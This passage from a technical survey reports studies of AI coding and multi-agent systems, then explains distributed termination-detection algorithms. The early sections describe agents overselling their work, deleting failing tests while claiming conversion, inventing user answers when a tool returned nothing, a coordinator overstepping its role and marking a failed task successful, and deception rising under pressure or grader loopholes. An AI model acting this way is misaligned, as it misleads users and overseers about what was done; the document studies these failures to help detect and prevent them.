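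There is some evidence that coordinators repeat subagents' claims without checking them. The system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The quoted passage gives no rate for this behavior.

The study that introduced MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, does count missing and faulty checks. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven frameworks. The latest version of the paper covers 1,642 recorded runs and gives these shares of the failures found:

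| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Agents do not recognize the conditions for stopping | 12.4% |
| Verification is incorrect | 9.1% |
| Verification is absent or incomplete | 8.2% |
| The run ends prematurely | 6.2% |

The two types of verification failure together account for 17.3% of all failures, nearly three times the share of premature endings. These percentages are shares of the failures recorded in older models and frameworks, so they don't measure the chance that a run will fail.

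Other failures appear when agents each hold separate private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures in these systems, including one in which an agent files its result while a request it sent is still outstanding. The paper compares this with premature termination in MAST. Because the agent sent the request, a list of unanswered requests would be enough to catch the error, even if the agent couldn't see what the recipient was doing.

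### Rates in real sessions

The laboratory studies use tasks that researchers chose, but Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an organization that studies AI behavior. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang looked for "overselling", in which an agent's messages make its work seem more complete or better verified than the session record supports.

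Severe overselling, meaning cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. In one example, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it could not get to work. The deletion appeared in the agent's own reasoning, so its claim contradicted its records.

In another case, an agent was supposed to interview the user and record decisions that other agents would treat as fixed. Its question tool was broken and returned an empty answer 16 times. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the agent invented an answer each time and saved it as the user's decision. Any later agent that relied on the file would have been misled, because the record looked valid.

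Coordinators also produced false records directly. One had been told to coordinate and not to implement, but when it noticed that a worker had failed, it made the changes itself and marked the worker's task as a success. A runtime that stored only the final status would not show that the worker never completed the task.

The field rate is far below the laboratory rates. On OverclaimBench, 54.6% of all runs ended in a misleading report, about 30 times the 1.8% in SWE-chat. Several differences between the studies help explain this:

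- Transluce's figure covers only severe cases, while OverclaimBench counts any undisclosed gap. An agent that listed a menu link as "verified working" without being able to see the page was overselling, but the study did not rate the case as severe.
- Omissions are hard to find in ordinary sessions. Transluce's judge had to read a whole transcript and notice something missing, whereas OverclaimBench had a list of required files and a program that identified the untouched ones.
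- Transluce tried to avoid false accusations. A second model argued against every verdict of severe misconduct, and the rubric told the first to answer "false" if severity was unclear.
- The laboratory tasks were harder to report on honestly. OverclaimBench used large collections because small ones did not reliably produce false claims, and Guo and colleagues made success impossible.

None of these studies ran the same tasks in both settings, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. The 1.8% is probably a low estimate of all overselling in SWE-chat, and the 54.6% is a high estimate for everyday work. The difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions shows that field rates depend on who uses the agents and for what.

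Small additions to a task can greatly change laboratory results. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,532 pairs of tasks, with the same facts and tools within each pair. One version was neutral, and the other added pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to escape checks, or a conflict between goals. On tasks that required agents to report what their tools had returned, the share of deceptive runs rose from 2.2% to 36.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 9.3% to 36.0% for Claude Opus 5.

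The rise was larger in long tasks with several progress reports, averaging 56 percentage points across nine models. Grok 4.5 went from 3.1% to 99.6%. A low rate under neutral conditions is therefore a poor predictor of how the same model will report when a deadline is close. One of the added opportunities was a system that checked only whether the attachments were complete and accepted the agent's own review status, which closely resembles a runtime that accepts a completion claim. The figures above combine all four kinds of addition, so they don't isolate the effect of accepting the agent's status.

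### Explanations from training

One explanation is that training teaches models to appear successful. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes highly scored behavior more likely. A grader that sees only the final report may score a convincing false claim of completion as highly as real work. It may also give a lower score to a report that admits a gap, which would make the model less likely to disclose gaps.

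Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could produce false completion claims. In specification gaming, the model learns to satisfy a grader that can't distinguish completed work from work that is only claimed. In goal misgeneralization, the grader may be accurate, but the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. Training then rewards a model that aims to report completion just as much as one that aims to complete tasks. The two would behave differently only later, on tasks where the work is long but claiming completion is still easy.

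Rewarding a whole run with a single score may contribute to false completion claims. If the run earns a high score, training can reinforce everything the agent did in it, including an inaccurate progress report that no grader examined.

Smyth and colleagues did not test these explanations. The most direct support comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. The problem therefore persisted, but the study can't show whether the new training had any effect, because it included no version of GPT-5.6 without that training.

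Within each of the two model families in the delegation experiment, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading. This fits the training explanation, since greater capability wouldn't remove a reward for appearing finished, but other explanations could also account for it.

### Lost context

An agent may also make a false claim because it has lost track of what happened. In the simplest case, the conversation outgrows the context window and the model no longer has the earlier part. OverclaimBench largely rules this out as the reason proprietary models left files unread, because the largest collection filled 76% of the smallest window and the others filled 27% or less. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out that context limits affected the four models with downloadable weights.

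A model might not use all the information in its context window. For example, it might have a complete list of files and still fail to compare it with the files it opened. In the StageIF tests, telling models the true stage hardly helped, so missing information was not the main problem there.

With delegation, the coordinator instead lacks context because the system is designed to keep most of a worker's activity from it. The 1,200-run experiment changed this together with everything else about delegation, so it did not test the effect of missing context separately. A further experiment could do so by giving some coordinators a list, compiled by the runtime, of every file their workers had opened. If false claims then became rare, lack of information would be a major cause. If they remained common, the cause would have to be how coordinators use or report the information they have.

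### Diffused responsibility

In a team, each agent may attend to its own part and leave the overall result to others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Aligning AI Teams* with five Anthropic models. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the budget goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

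In one condition, a single agent did the whole job; in the other, a manager divided it among eight programmers who could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

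Srinivasan and colleagues then had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the assembled program, whether it discovered a harmful result, and what it did next. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check the whole system, and more likely to ignore a problem they saw, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. In a statistical analysis, this behavior accounted for a substantial part of the gap between teams and single agents.

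The researchers also tested remedies and found that a group chat and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for meeting it, with permission to change any file. This result supports the explanation more strongly than the transcripts alone, because changing who was responsible also changed the outcome. However, the specification itself also made agents more cautious.

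Of the three explanations, diffused responsibility therefore has the most direct experimental test, but that test measured safety decisions, not completion claims. In both cases, every worker can finish its assigned part while nobody checks the whole. Completion claims differ, however, because a coordinator that reports to the user is already clearly responsible for the report. None of the experiments tested whether putting one agent in charge of accounting for all delegated work would make the final claim more accurate.

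The software that ran these teams ended a run when every agent's queue of tasks and messages was empty, or when a limit expired. Neither condition required any agent to have tested the assembled program.

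## Tracking delegated work by acknowledgements and credit

The software that ran those teams could inspect every agent's queue. A coordinator whose workers delegate in turn often can't. In the file review, for example, C doesn't know that B exists. A complete list of workers would solve this only if each delegation were recorded before C next checked the list. Two algorithms from the 1980s work without a list. Both add a little bookkeeping to every message that hands over work, so C can tell that some work is still outstanding without knowing what it is or who has it.

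In agent software the runtime can do this bookkeeping, so the models need no extra instructions.

### Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm

Dijkstra and Scholten designed their algorithm for work that spreads from a single process, the root. In the file review, the root is C. The receiver of a basic message must eventually return an acknowledgement, which is a control message, and the algorithm depends on when it does so. Each process keeps two items:

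- a count of the basic messages it has sent that nobody has acknowledged yet;
- a parent link, which names the process whose message drew it into the work.

When a process that is not taking part receives a message, it records the sender as its parent and withholds the acknowledgement. While it has a parent, it acknowledges every other message immediately. It sends the withheld acknowledgement only when it is passive and all the messages it sent have been acknowledged. It then clears its parent link and drops out, although a later message can bring it back under a different parent. The root has no parent, so it announces termination when it meets the same two conditions.

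The rules fit into a few lines of pseudocode, which here follow the version that Fokkink (2015), in *Distributed Algorithms*, gives in prose:

```
at the start:
    count = 0;  parent = none

when sending a basic message:
    count = count + 1

when receiving a basic message from s:
    become active
    if this is not the root and parent = none:
        parent = s               (acknowledge s later)
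    else:
        acknowledge s now

when receiving an acknowledgement:
    count = count - 1

whenever passive and count = 0:
    if this is the root:
        announce termination
    else if parent is not none:
        acknowledge parent;  parent = none
```

A process doesn't have to remember which workers it sent messages to, because the count is enough. Dijkstra and Scholten's own version also lets a process delay its other acknowledgements, as long as it sends the one to its parent last, an order they describe as "very first in, very last out".

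The immediate acknowledgements prevent a deadlock. If A and B both withheld every acknowledgement until their own counts reached zero, B would send its findings to A and wait for A to acknowledge them, while A waited for B to acknowledge the ten files. Neither would ever send its acknowledgement, so C would never announce that the review had finished.

### The file review with acknowledgements

Suppose that B sends its findings to A, which forwards them to C. The table shows each agent's count after each event.

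| Event | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C asks A to review 40 files; A's parent is now C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A hands ten files to B; B's parent is now A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sends its report to C and becomes passive | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C acknowledges the report | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B sends its findings to A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A wakes and acknowledges the findings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A forwards the findings to C, which acknowledges them | 1 | 1 | 0 |
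| B is passive with a count of zero, so it acknowledges A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A is passive with a count of zero, so it acknowledges C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows the point where C went wrong before. This time C's count is still 1, because A cannot acknowledge C's request until B acknowledges A's. C must therefore wait, even though it still has no information about B.

A's report is a basic message that a model wrote and may be inaccurate, whereas the acknowledgement is a signal from the runtime that A and everything A started have stopped. The report is also a tracked message, so C cannot announce termination while the report is still in transit.

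Engineers could get a similar guarantee by keeping every worker's task open until all its own workers have finished, as Claude Code does in interactive sessions. Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* that on a supercomputer, if a waiting task occupies a processor and the tree of tasks has more nodes than there are processors, the waiting tasks can leave no processors free for the tasks they are waiting for. Under Dijkstra and Scholten's rules, A only withholds an acknowledgement, so it needs no processor while it waits and can still accept more files.

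### Why the announcement is neither early nor missing

An early announcement is impossible because the parent links form a tree with C at the root. Call a process engaged if it is active or has a count above zero. The argument has four steps:

1. Every engaged worker has a parent, because it clears the link only when it is passive with a count of zero.
2. Its parent is engaged too. The parent sent a message that the worker has not acknowledged, so the parent's count is at least 1.
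3. The links cannot form a loop. A process takes a parent only when it has none, and at that moment its count is zero, so no other process can have it as a parent.
4. Following the links upward from any engaged worker therefore leads to C, whose count must be at least 1.

A message in transit is also covered, because its sender has a count above zero and is engaged. So if C is passive and its count is zero, no worker is active and no basic message is in transit, which means the computation has terminated globally.

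The proof that C eventually announces completion relies on counting unacknowledged messages. Let $\mathrm{in}_p$ be the number of messages that process $p$ has received but not acknowledged, and $\mathrm{out}_p$ the number it has sent that have not been acknowledged. Once the work has ended, no process sends basic messages, so each acknowledgement reduces the total outstanding, and the acknowledgements must eventually stop.

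Consider the system when they have stopped and nothing is in transit. A worker can then owe at most one acknowledgement, the one to its parent, and a worker that owes it must be waiting for at least one itself, since otherwise it would have sent it. This gives $\mathrm{in}_p \le \mathrm{out}_p$ for every worker, and the inequality also holds for the root, which owes nothing. Each unacknowledged message adds one to the receiver's $\mathrm{in}$ and one to the sender's $\mathrm{out}$, so

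$$\sum_p \mathrm{in}_p = \sum_p \mathrm{out}_p.$$

If no term on the left exceeds its counterpart on the right and the sums are equal, every pair is equal. The root has $\mathrm{in} = 0$, so its count is also zero, and it announces termination.

Neither argument depends on who may send work to whom, so two workers may delegate to the same third worker, and delegation may form cycles. *EWD687a* (2021), a specification of the algorithm in the formal language TLA+, comes with animations of the tree growing and shrinking in runs with four and six processes.

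### Credit recovery

Mattern and Huang independently proposed another method in 1989, Mattern, in *Global Quiescence Detection Based on Credit Distribution and Recovery*, and Huang, in *Detecting Termination of Distributed Computations by External Agents*. It replaces the counts and parent links with a fixed amount of credit that the processes divide among themselves (some authors call the credit weight). The rules are short:

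1. The root starts with credit 1, and everyone else has none.
2. A process that sends a basic message attaches part of its credit to the message and keeps the rest.
3. A process that receives a basic message adds the attached credit to its own.
4. A worker that becomes passive returns all its credit to the root.
5. The root announces termination when it is passive and holds credit 1 again.

In the file review, each sender attaches half of its credit to the message. An agent that sends its last message before going idle attaches all its remaining credit, so it doesn't need a separate message to return it.

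| Event | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C asks A to review 40 files | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A hands ten files to B | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A reports to C and becomes passive | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B sends its findings to A and becomes passive | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A forwards the findings to C and becomes passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When A's report arrives, C holds 3/4 of the credit. Because a quarter is still missing, C can conclude that work remains somewhere without needing a message that mentions B.

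The method relies on an invariant, a statement that stays true through every step. Let $c_p$ be the credit of process $p$ and $c_m$ the credit attached to message $m$, including messages that only return credit. Then at every moment

$$\sum_{p} c_p + \sum_{m \text{ in transit}} c_m = 1,$$

and every active worker and every basic message in transit has some credit. Sending, receiving and returning only move credit around, so the total cannot change. If C holds the full 1, nothing is left for anybody else, so no worker is active and no basic message is in transit. In the other direction, once all work has stopped, every worker has returned its credit, and C will hold 1 as soon as the last return arrives.

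The invariant also covers the case where every process is passive but a message is still in transit. In Fokkink's example, the root starts with 12 units. At one point all three processes are passive, but the root has only 10.5 units. The other 1.5 are attached to a message that will wake a worker when it arrives.

C learns from the shortfall only that the total is below 1, not how much work remains. C would see the same 3/4 if B had one file left, had ten left, or had split its quarter among a hundred further workers.

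### When the fractions become too small

Halving a number again and again eventually exhausts the precision of a computer's arithmetic, a problem known as underflow. It may seem like something that only enormous computations would encounter, but a single busy worker is enough. Suppose that C gives A credit 1/2, and A then sends 53 messages and attaches half of its remaining credit to each. A is left with $2^{-54}$. If the 53 recipients return their credit in the order in which A sent it, C should hold

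$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + 2^{-54} = 1 - 2^{-54}.$$

Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds this to exactly 1, so C would announce termination while A was still working. Exact fractions avoid the error, but the numbers in messages become longer as the splitting continues.

One remedy is to let a worker that runs short of credit create more, but it must tell the root and wait for a reply before sending anything else. Suppose the root, C, holds 3/4 and a worker, B, holds 1/4. B creates another 1/4 and, without waiting for C's reply, attaches it to a request to another worker, D. B then finishes and returns its original 1/4. If this return reaches C before the news of the extra credit, C holds 1 and announces termination while D is still working.

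The worker can also start a separate round of credit with itself as the root. It returns its original credit to C only when it is passive and its own round has finished. The worker must keep the two kinds of credit apart, and waiting for its own round delays the final announcement.

Bosilca and colleagues explain that Mattern suggested restricting credit to powers of two, so that a process stores only the exponent. A credit of $2^{-20}$ is stored as 20, and halving it means adding 1. The sum of two such credits is usually not a power of two, so an active worker that receives a message sends the attached credit to the root instead of adding it to its own. This solves the storage problem, but the root must still add up all the credit accurately, and the workers send more control messages.

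Bosilca and colleagues represent credit as whole numbers instead. Every process starts with the same large number of units, and each message must carry at least one. A process that runs low borrows more from the controlling process, which tracks the total it has issued and announces termination when it has every unit back. A process with no units must hold its messages until the loan arrives. To make such delays rare, processes ask for loans early and adjust how they split their credit. A process with plenty divides it equally among its outgoing messages and itself, while one with little attaches a small fixed amount to each message. In their simulations, processes rarely had to borrow.

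### What the two methods cost

Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm uses exactly one acknowledgement for every basic message, so the five basic messages in the table above led to five acknowledgements. With credit, a worker sends a control message only when it becomes passive. If A receives 20 messages while it is active, it returns its credit once, whereas under Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm it would send 20 acknowledgements. A worker becomes passive at most once for each message that wakes it, so the basic credit method never needs more returns than basic messages. The remedies for small credit fractions can add control messages.

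Attaching all remaining credit to a worker's last message can eliminate many more control messages. Bosilca and colleagues analyzed a case where each process passes the job to another at random in a single message and immediately goes idle. With 100 processes and an expected 10,000 moves, acknowledging each move would take about 10,000 control messages, and the original credit algorithm would need slightly more. Their version needs at most 200 on average, including the final broadcast that tells every process the job is over, and this limit doesn't grow with the number of moves.

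The saving is possible only if the software can recognize a worker's last message. An agent's runtime usually can, since the final report is the reply that ends the agent's loop.

Credit doesn't always outperform other approaches. Bosilca and colleagues also simulated trees of tasks that can create further tasks, and compared their version with an algorithm that repeatedly adds up message counts from all the processes. When they assigned tasks in rotation, the counting algorithm sent about a third as many control messages as theirs on a tree of 47 tasks, but three and a half times as many on a tree of 202,007. With random assignment and more than 100 processes, the counting algorithm sent fewer control messages than theirs.

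For a team of language-model agents, the number of control messages will rarely decide the matter. Ordinary software handles a control message in a fraction of a second, while most basic messages lead to at least one call to a model. Other differences are likely to matter more:

| | Acknowledgements | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| C's test | passive, with a count of 0 | passive, with credit 1 |
| Control messages | one per basic message | at most one each time a worker becomes passive |
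| Route back to C | step by step up the parent links | straight to C |
| What a stored record shows | the chain of delegation from C to each open task | how much credit is missing |

The route affects how soon C can announce that the work has finished. In a chain of ten delegations, which is Docker's limit, ten acknowledgements must be sent one after another once the last worker finishes. With credit, the last worker can return its share directly to C.

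If a runtime stores all the parent links in one place, an operator investigating why the review hasn't finished can see that A is waiting for B. Missing credit doesn't show where the delay is unless the runtime also records where the credit went.

### Why control messages are unavoidable

Chandy and Misra (1985), in *How processes learn*, proved that any detection algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least as many control messages as there are basic messages. No algorithm can therefore guarantee detection with only a handful of control messages however long the work lasts.

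Their proof starts from a definition of knowledge. A process can distinguish two runs only if its own events differ between them: what it sent, what it received and what it did internally. It knows a fact only if that fact holds in every run that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. From this they derive two results:

- After the work has ended, some process must send a control message without first receiving any message. Detecting termination means gaining knowledge about other processes, and a process can gain such knowledge only through messages.
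- A process must sometimes send a control message although the work has not ended, because it cannot distinguish its situation from one in which the work has ended.

An example with two agents, C and A, shows how these combine. C sends A a file and becomes passive. A reviews it, finds no bugs and becomes passive without reporting. The work is over, so one of them must send a control message unprompted. If A sends it, A must also send it when C is still active and about to send another file, because A's own events are the same in both cases. If C sends 100 files, each after A has dealt with the last, A sends 100 control messages for 100 basic ones.

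Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm always uses exactly as many control messages as basic messages, and no algorithm can use fewer in the worst case. The job that moved 10,000 times with at most 200 control messages doesn't contradict this, because it isn't a worst case. A process that goes idle in that job has always just passed its credit on, so it has none to return. In the example with 100 files, A goes idle without sending anything, so it must return its credit every time.

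Chandy and Misra also show that no process can track a changing fact about another process exactly at all times. A display that shows C whether B is active must therefore sometimes be out of date or list B's status as unknown, however often B sends updates.

### What both methods assume

The two proofs hold only under certain conditions, and breaking a condition leads to a predictable error.

| What goes wrong | Effect | Error |
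|---|---|---|
| The network loses a message | An acknowledgement or some credit never comes back | missing termination |
| A worker crashes | It never acknowledges its parent or returns its credit | missing termination |
| The network delivers a control message twice | C's count is too low or its credit too high | premature termination |
| The runtime records a busy worker as passive | The worker is released too soon | premature termination |
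| A worker hands over work by an untracked route | No count or credit covers that work | premature termination |

Communication software usually resends lost messages. Bosilca and colleagues assume a reliable network because the standard libraries on supercomputers already do this. The same software must also discard duplicates, because the algorithms would count a repeated acknowledgement as a new one. Crashes need separate handling, since C cannot tell from its count or credit alone whether B has failed or is just slow. If B has crashed, both methods leave C waiting too long, which is safer than telling the user something false.

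For agents, the accuracy of the passive state matters most, because a mistake there produces a false announcement. If the runtime marked B as passive whenever B wrote "completed", every weakness of such statements would carry over into the algorithm. The runtime should instead observe whether B's loop is still running and whether any command or timer could still wake B. If B stops after reading four of its ten files, it is passive, and outcome verification has to find the six unread files.

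Untracked routes are easy to overlook in agent software. A might write the ten file names into a shared document that B checks every few minutes. The runtime then carries no basic message from A to B, so A's count stays at zero and A keeps all its credit.

Both methods also assume that all the work starts from C. If the user writes directly to B during the review, B becomes active with no parent and no credit from C. Shavit and Francez extended Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm to keep a separate tree for each starting process. A process whose tree has disappeared must then check that no other tree remains before it announces termination.

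## Detecting termination by polling, message counts and snapshots

A detector can ask every agent whether it is passive and how many messages it has sent and received. Unlike acknowledgements and credit, which track work outward from the agent that started it, this method works even when the user starts several agents directly. But the agents answer at different times, so a detector that only adds up the counts can still falsely announce termination, as it can with simple polling.

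### How a poll goes wrong

To keep the counts small, suppose A already has its 40 files when the review starts, so the counts don't include a request from C. C runs the detector and asks B first, then A. In the table, "1/0" means one message sent and none received.

| Step | Event | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C asks B, which answers "passive, 0/0" | active, 0/0 | passive, 0/0 |
| 2 | A sends ten files to B | active, 1/0 | passive, 0/0 |
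| 3 | B receives the files and starts reading | active, 1/0 | active, 0/1 |
| 4 | B sends A a confirmation | active, 1/0 | active, 1/1 |
| 5 | A reads the confirmation and becomes passive | passive, 1/1 | active, 1/1 |
| 6 | C asks A, which answers "passive, 1/1" | passive, 1/1 | active, 1/1 |

Both workers have answered "passive", and their answers total one message sent and one received. C is passive too and has sent and received nothing. The totals balance, but B still has ten files to read.

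The totals include A's sending of the files but not B's receipt of them, which came after B's answer. They also include A's receipt of the confirmation but not B's sending of it, which makes the confirmation what Bosilca and colleagues call an orphan. The two omissions cancel, so the sent and received totals still match. Asking A first wouldn't solve the problem, because the same thing can happen with the roles reversed.

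Separate counts for each pair of agents would have exposed the error. The answers show one message sent and none received from A to B, and none sent and one received from B to A. *Termination Detection* defines the terminated state by equal sent and received counts on every channel, and that test is safe even when the answers come from different moments.

To see why, suppose that every agent answered "passive" and every pair's counts match, but some agent received a message after answering. Take the earliest such receipt. There are two cases:

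- The sender sent the message after giving its own answer. It was passive when it answered, so an even earlier message must have woken it.
- The sender sent the message before answering. Its count then includes a message that the receiver's count lacks. The counts can match only if the receiver had already counted another message from the same sender, one sent after the sender's answer. Again, an even earlier message must have woken the sender.

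Both cases contradict the choice of the earliest receipt, so no agent received anything after answering. Every agent is therefore still passive, and because the counts match, no messages are in transit.

Lai and Yang (1987), in *On Distributed Snapshots*, proved more generally that a system can detect termination, deadlock and several other stable properties from states that the processes record without coordinating. The drawback is the number of counts, which in a team of 20 agents can reach 38 per answer and 760 in total. Ordinary software handles that easily, so this is a reasonable choice for a small team. The better-known methods need only one or two numbers per agent.

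### A token on a ring

*Derivation of a Termination Detection Algorithm for Distributed Computations* (Dijkstra, Feijen and van Gasteren, 1983) arranges $N$ machines in a ring, numbered from 0 to $N-1$. Machine 0 starts a round by sending a token, a small control message, to machine $N-1$. The token then passes from machine to machine in descending order until it returns to machine 0.

They assume that messages arrive instantaneously, so nothing is ever in transit and the detector only has to establish that every machine is passive. The machines and the token each have a color, white or black, and follow these rules:

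1. A machine keeps the token while it is active and passes it on once it is passive.
2. A machine that sends a basic message turns black.
3. A black machine turns the token black when passing it on, and then turns white itself. A white machine leaves the token's color unchanged.
4. Machine 0 starts each round by turning white and sending a white token.
5. When the token returns, machine 0 announces termination if it is passive and both it and the token are white. If either is black, it starts another round.

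If C is machine 0, A is machine 1 and B is machine 2, the token visits B before A, as the poll did. B passes on a white token. A then sends B the ten files and turns black, so it later passes on a black token. C therefore starts another round instead of announcing termination.

The proof uses an invariant. If $t$ is the number of the machine that has the token, then at least one of these statements is true at every moment:

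- Every machine numbered above $t$ is passive.
- Some machine numbered from 0 to $t$ is black.
- The token is black.

When a round starts, the first statement is true because there are no machines above $N-1$. It can become false only if a message wakes a machine that the token has already left. All such machines were passive until then, so the message must have come from a machine that the token hasn't yet left. Sending the message turned that machine black. That machine turns the token black when it passes it on, and the token stays black for the rest of the round. So if a white token returns to a white machine 0, the first statement must still be true, which means all the other machines are passive.

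The method fails when messages take time to arrive. Suppose A sends the ten files to B and becomes passive before they arrive. A is black, so the first round fails, but A turns white as the token leaves. If the files are still in transit during the second round, the token passes through only white, passive machines. C announces termination, and then the files arrive and wake B.

### Safra's version for delayed messages

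Shmuel Safra extended the ring to messages with delays, and Dijkstra described the result in EWD998, one of his numbered notes. According to *Understanding EWD998*, a rule-by-rule explanation of the note, each machine $i$ keeps a counter $c_i$ of messages sent minus messages received. At any moment, the counters add up to the number of messages in transit:

$$\text{messages in transit} = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} c_i.$$

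No machine can see all the counters at once, so the token collects them. It starts each round with the value $q = 0$, and every other machine adds its own counter when it passes the token on. A machine now turns black when it receives a message, not when it sends one. When the token returns, machine 0 announces termination only if four conditions hold:

- Machine 0 is passive.
- Machine 0 is white.
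- The token is white.
- $c_0 + q = 0$.

The next table applies these rules to the events that misled the poll. C's counter is 0 throughout.

| Event | $c_A$ | $c_B$ | Black agents | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B passes the token to A | 0 | 0 | none | white, 0 |
| A sends ten files to B | 1 | 0 | none | white, 0 |
| B receives the files | 1 | −1 | B | white, 0 |
| B sends A a confirmation | 1 | 0 | B | white, 0 |
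| A receives it and becomes passive | 0 | 0 | A, B | white, 0 |
| A passes the token to C | 0 | 0 | B | black, 0 |

C is passive and white, and $c_0 + q = 0$, so three of the four conditions hold. Only the token's color prevents a false announcement. The token is black because A was black when it passed the token on.

The invariant now has four statements, at least one of which is always true:

1. Every machine numbered above $t$ is passive, and their counters add up to $q$.
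2. The counters of machines 0 to $t$, plus $q$, add up to more than 0.
3. Some machine numbered from 0 to $t$ is black.
4. The token is black.

The file review shows how, when one statement stops being true, the next already is. Statement 1 is true until the files wake B. Just before that, the files are in transit, so all the counters add up to at least 1. The token has already collected B's earlier count, so statement 2 is true, and it stays true when B receives the files.

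Statement 2 can become false only when a machine that has not yet passed on the token receives a message. A has not yet passed on the token when it receives the confirmation, and it turns black, which makes statement 3 true. A then passes on the token, which makes statement 4 true until the round ends.

If all four of machine 0's conditions hold, statements 2, 3 and 4 are false, so statement 1 is true. The other machines are therefore passive, and the number of messages in transit is $c_0 + q = 0$.

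In the second round of the file review, the token waits at B until B has read its files. B sends its findings to A and passes on a black token with value 1, since B has sent two messages and received one. A receives the findings, reports to C and passes on the token with its value unchanged, because A has sent two messages and received two. C has received one message, so $c_0 + q = -1 + 1 = 0$, but C and the token are both black, so C starts a third round. In that round the sum is the same and everything is white, so C announces termination. The three rounds take nine control messages, and the review itself takes four basic messages.

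In Safra's version, if the work ends during a round, machine 0 may have to finish that round and run two more before announcing termination, one to clear the old colors and one to confirm. Fokkink and colleagues describe an improved version that announces termination within one trip of the token around the ring after the work ends.

In the improved version, each machine counts how many times it has passed on the token and attaches that count to its basic messages. B's confirmation carries the count 1 while A is still at 0, so the message has overtaken the token and A must turn black. The ten files carry the count 0 and reach B when B is already at 1, so B can stay white. Any machine that has the token can announce termination, not just machine 0. For the same events, this version needs six control messages instead of nine.

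Letting any machine announce termination also means that a message's receiver could announce it before the token has collected the sender's count. This can happen if neither machine has had the token yet in this round and the token reaches the receiver first. The receiver must turn black in this case too. Fokkink and colleagues report that the earlier paper proposing the improvement omitted this case, which could lead to a false announcement.

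### The four-counter method

Mattern's four-counter method, from 1987, uses two rounds of polling and no colors. In each round, the detector totals the messages everyone reports having sent and, separately, those received. It starts the second round only after the first has finished, and it announces termination only if all four totals are equal.

In the file review, the first round counts 1 message sent and 1 received. If the second round follows immediately, B and A each report 1 sent and 1 received, for totals of 2 sent and 2 received. The sent and received counts match within each round, but the totals differ between rounds, so the detector does not conclude that the work has finished. B would also report that it is active, but the counts alone are enough to prevent the error.

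The proof compares the first round's total of messages received, $R_1$, with the second round's total of messages sent, $S_2$. Let $R$ and $S$ be the true totals at a moment between the two rounds. Counts never decrease, and agents can't receive more messages than they have sent, so

$$R_1 \le R \le S \le S_2.$$

If $R_1 = S_2$, all four numbers are equal. Since $R = S$, no message was in transit at the moment between the rounds. Since $R_1 = R$, no agent received a message between its first answer and that moment. So if every agent was passive when it first answered, all of them were still passive then, and the work had ended before the second round began. In the file review, $R_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = 2$, so the condition fails.

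Bosilca and colleagues describe a version that arranges the processes in a tree. Each process waits until it is passive and has heard from all the processes below it, then sends the combined totals to its parent. If the totals at the root don't match those of the previous wave, the root sends a request down the tree to start another wave. The totals from each wave can therefore be compared with those from both the previous wave and the next one.

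Failed waves can generate many control messages. In the earlier example, 100 processes pass a job around at random for an expected 10,000 moves. All but one are idle at each move, so nearly every move triggers a wave through the whole tree. Bosilca and colleagues' analysis gives about a million control messages, compared with at most 200 for their credit method. Waves require far fewer messages when agents work for long periods, because an active agent delays the wave until it finishes.

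A detector can also avoid the second round of counting. *An Efficient Parallel Termination Detection Algorithm* (Baker, Crivelli and Jessup, 2004) describes a method that numbers the waves and attaches to each basic message the number of the last wave its sender completed. In the file review, B completes wave 1 before it sends its confirmation, which is therefore numbered 1. If A receives the confirmation before completing wave 1, A reports an infinite count and the wave fails. This method takes two passes through the tree, compared with four for an earlier two-phase method.

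Baker and colleagues' proof assumes that every process makes this check, but their printed pseudocode omits it for processes at the bottom of the tree. In the file review, if A and B were directly below C with nothing below them, the pseudocode would announce termination while B was still reading. Many agent teams have this shape, so an engineer who adopts the method should apply the check to every process.

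In tests on up to 512 processors of a supercomputer, a program that used the detector took at most about 0.2% longer on average than one that had a fixed stopping point and needed no detector. Average running times were four to five seconds, and the test was designed to make the detector's effect large.

### Snapshots of the whole system

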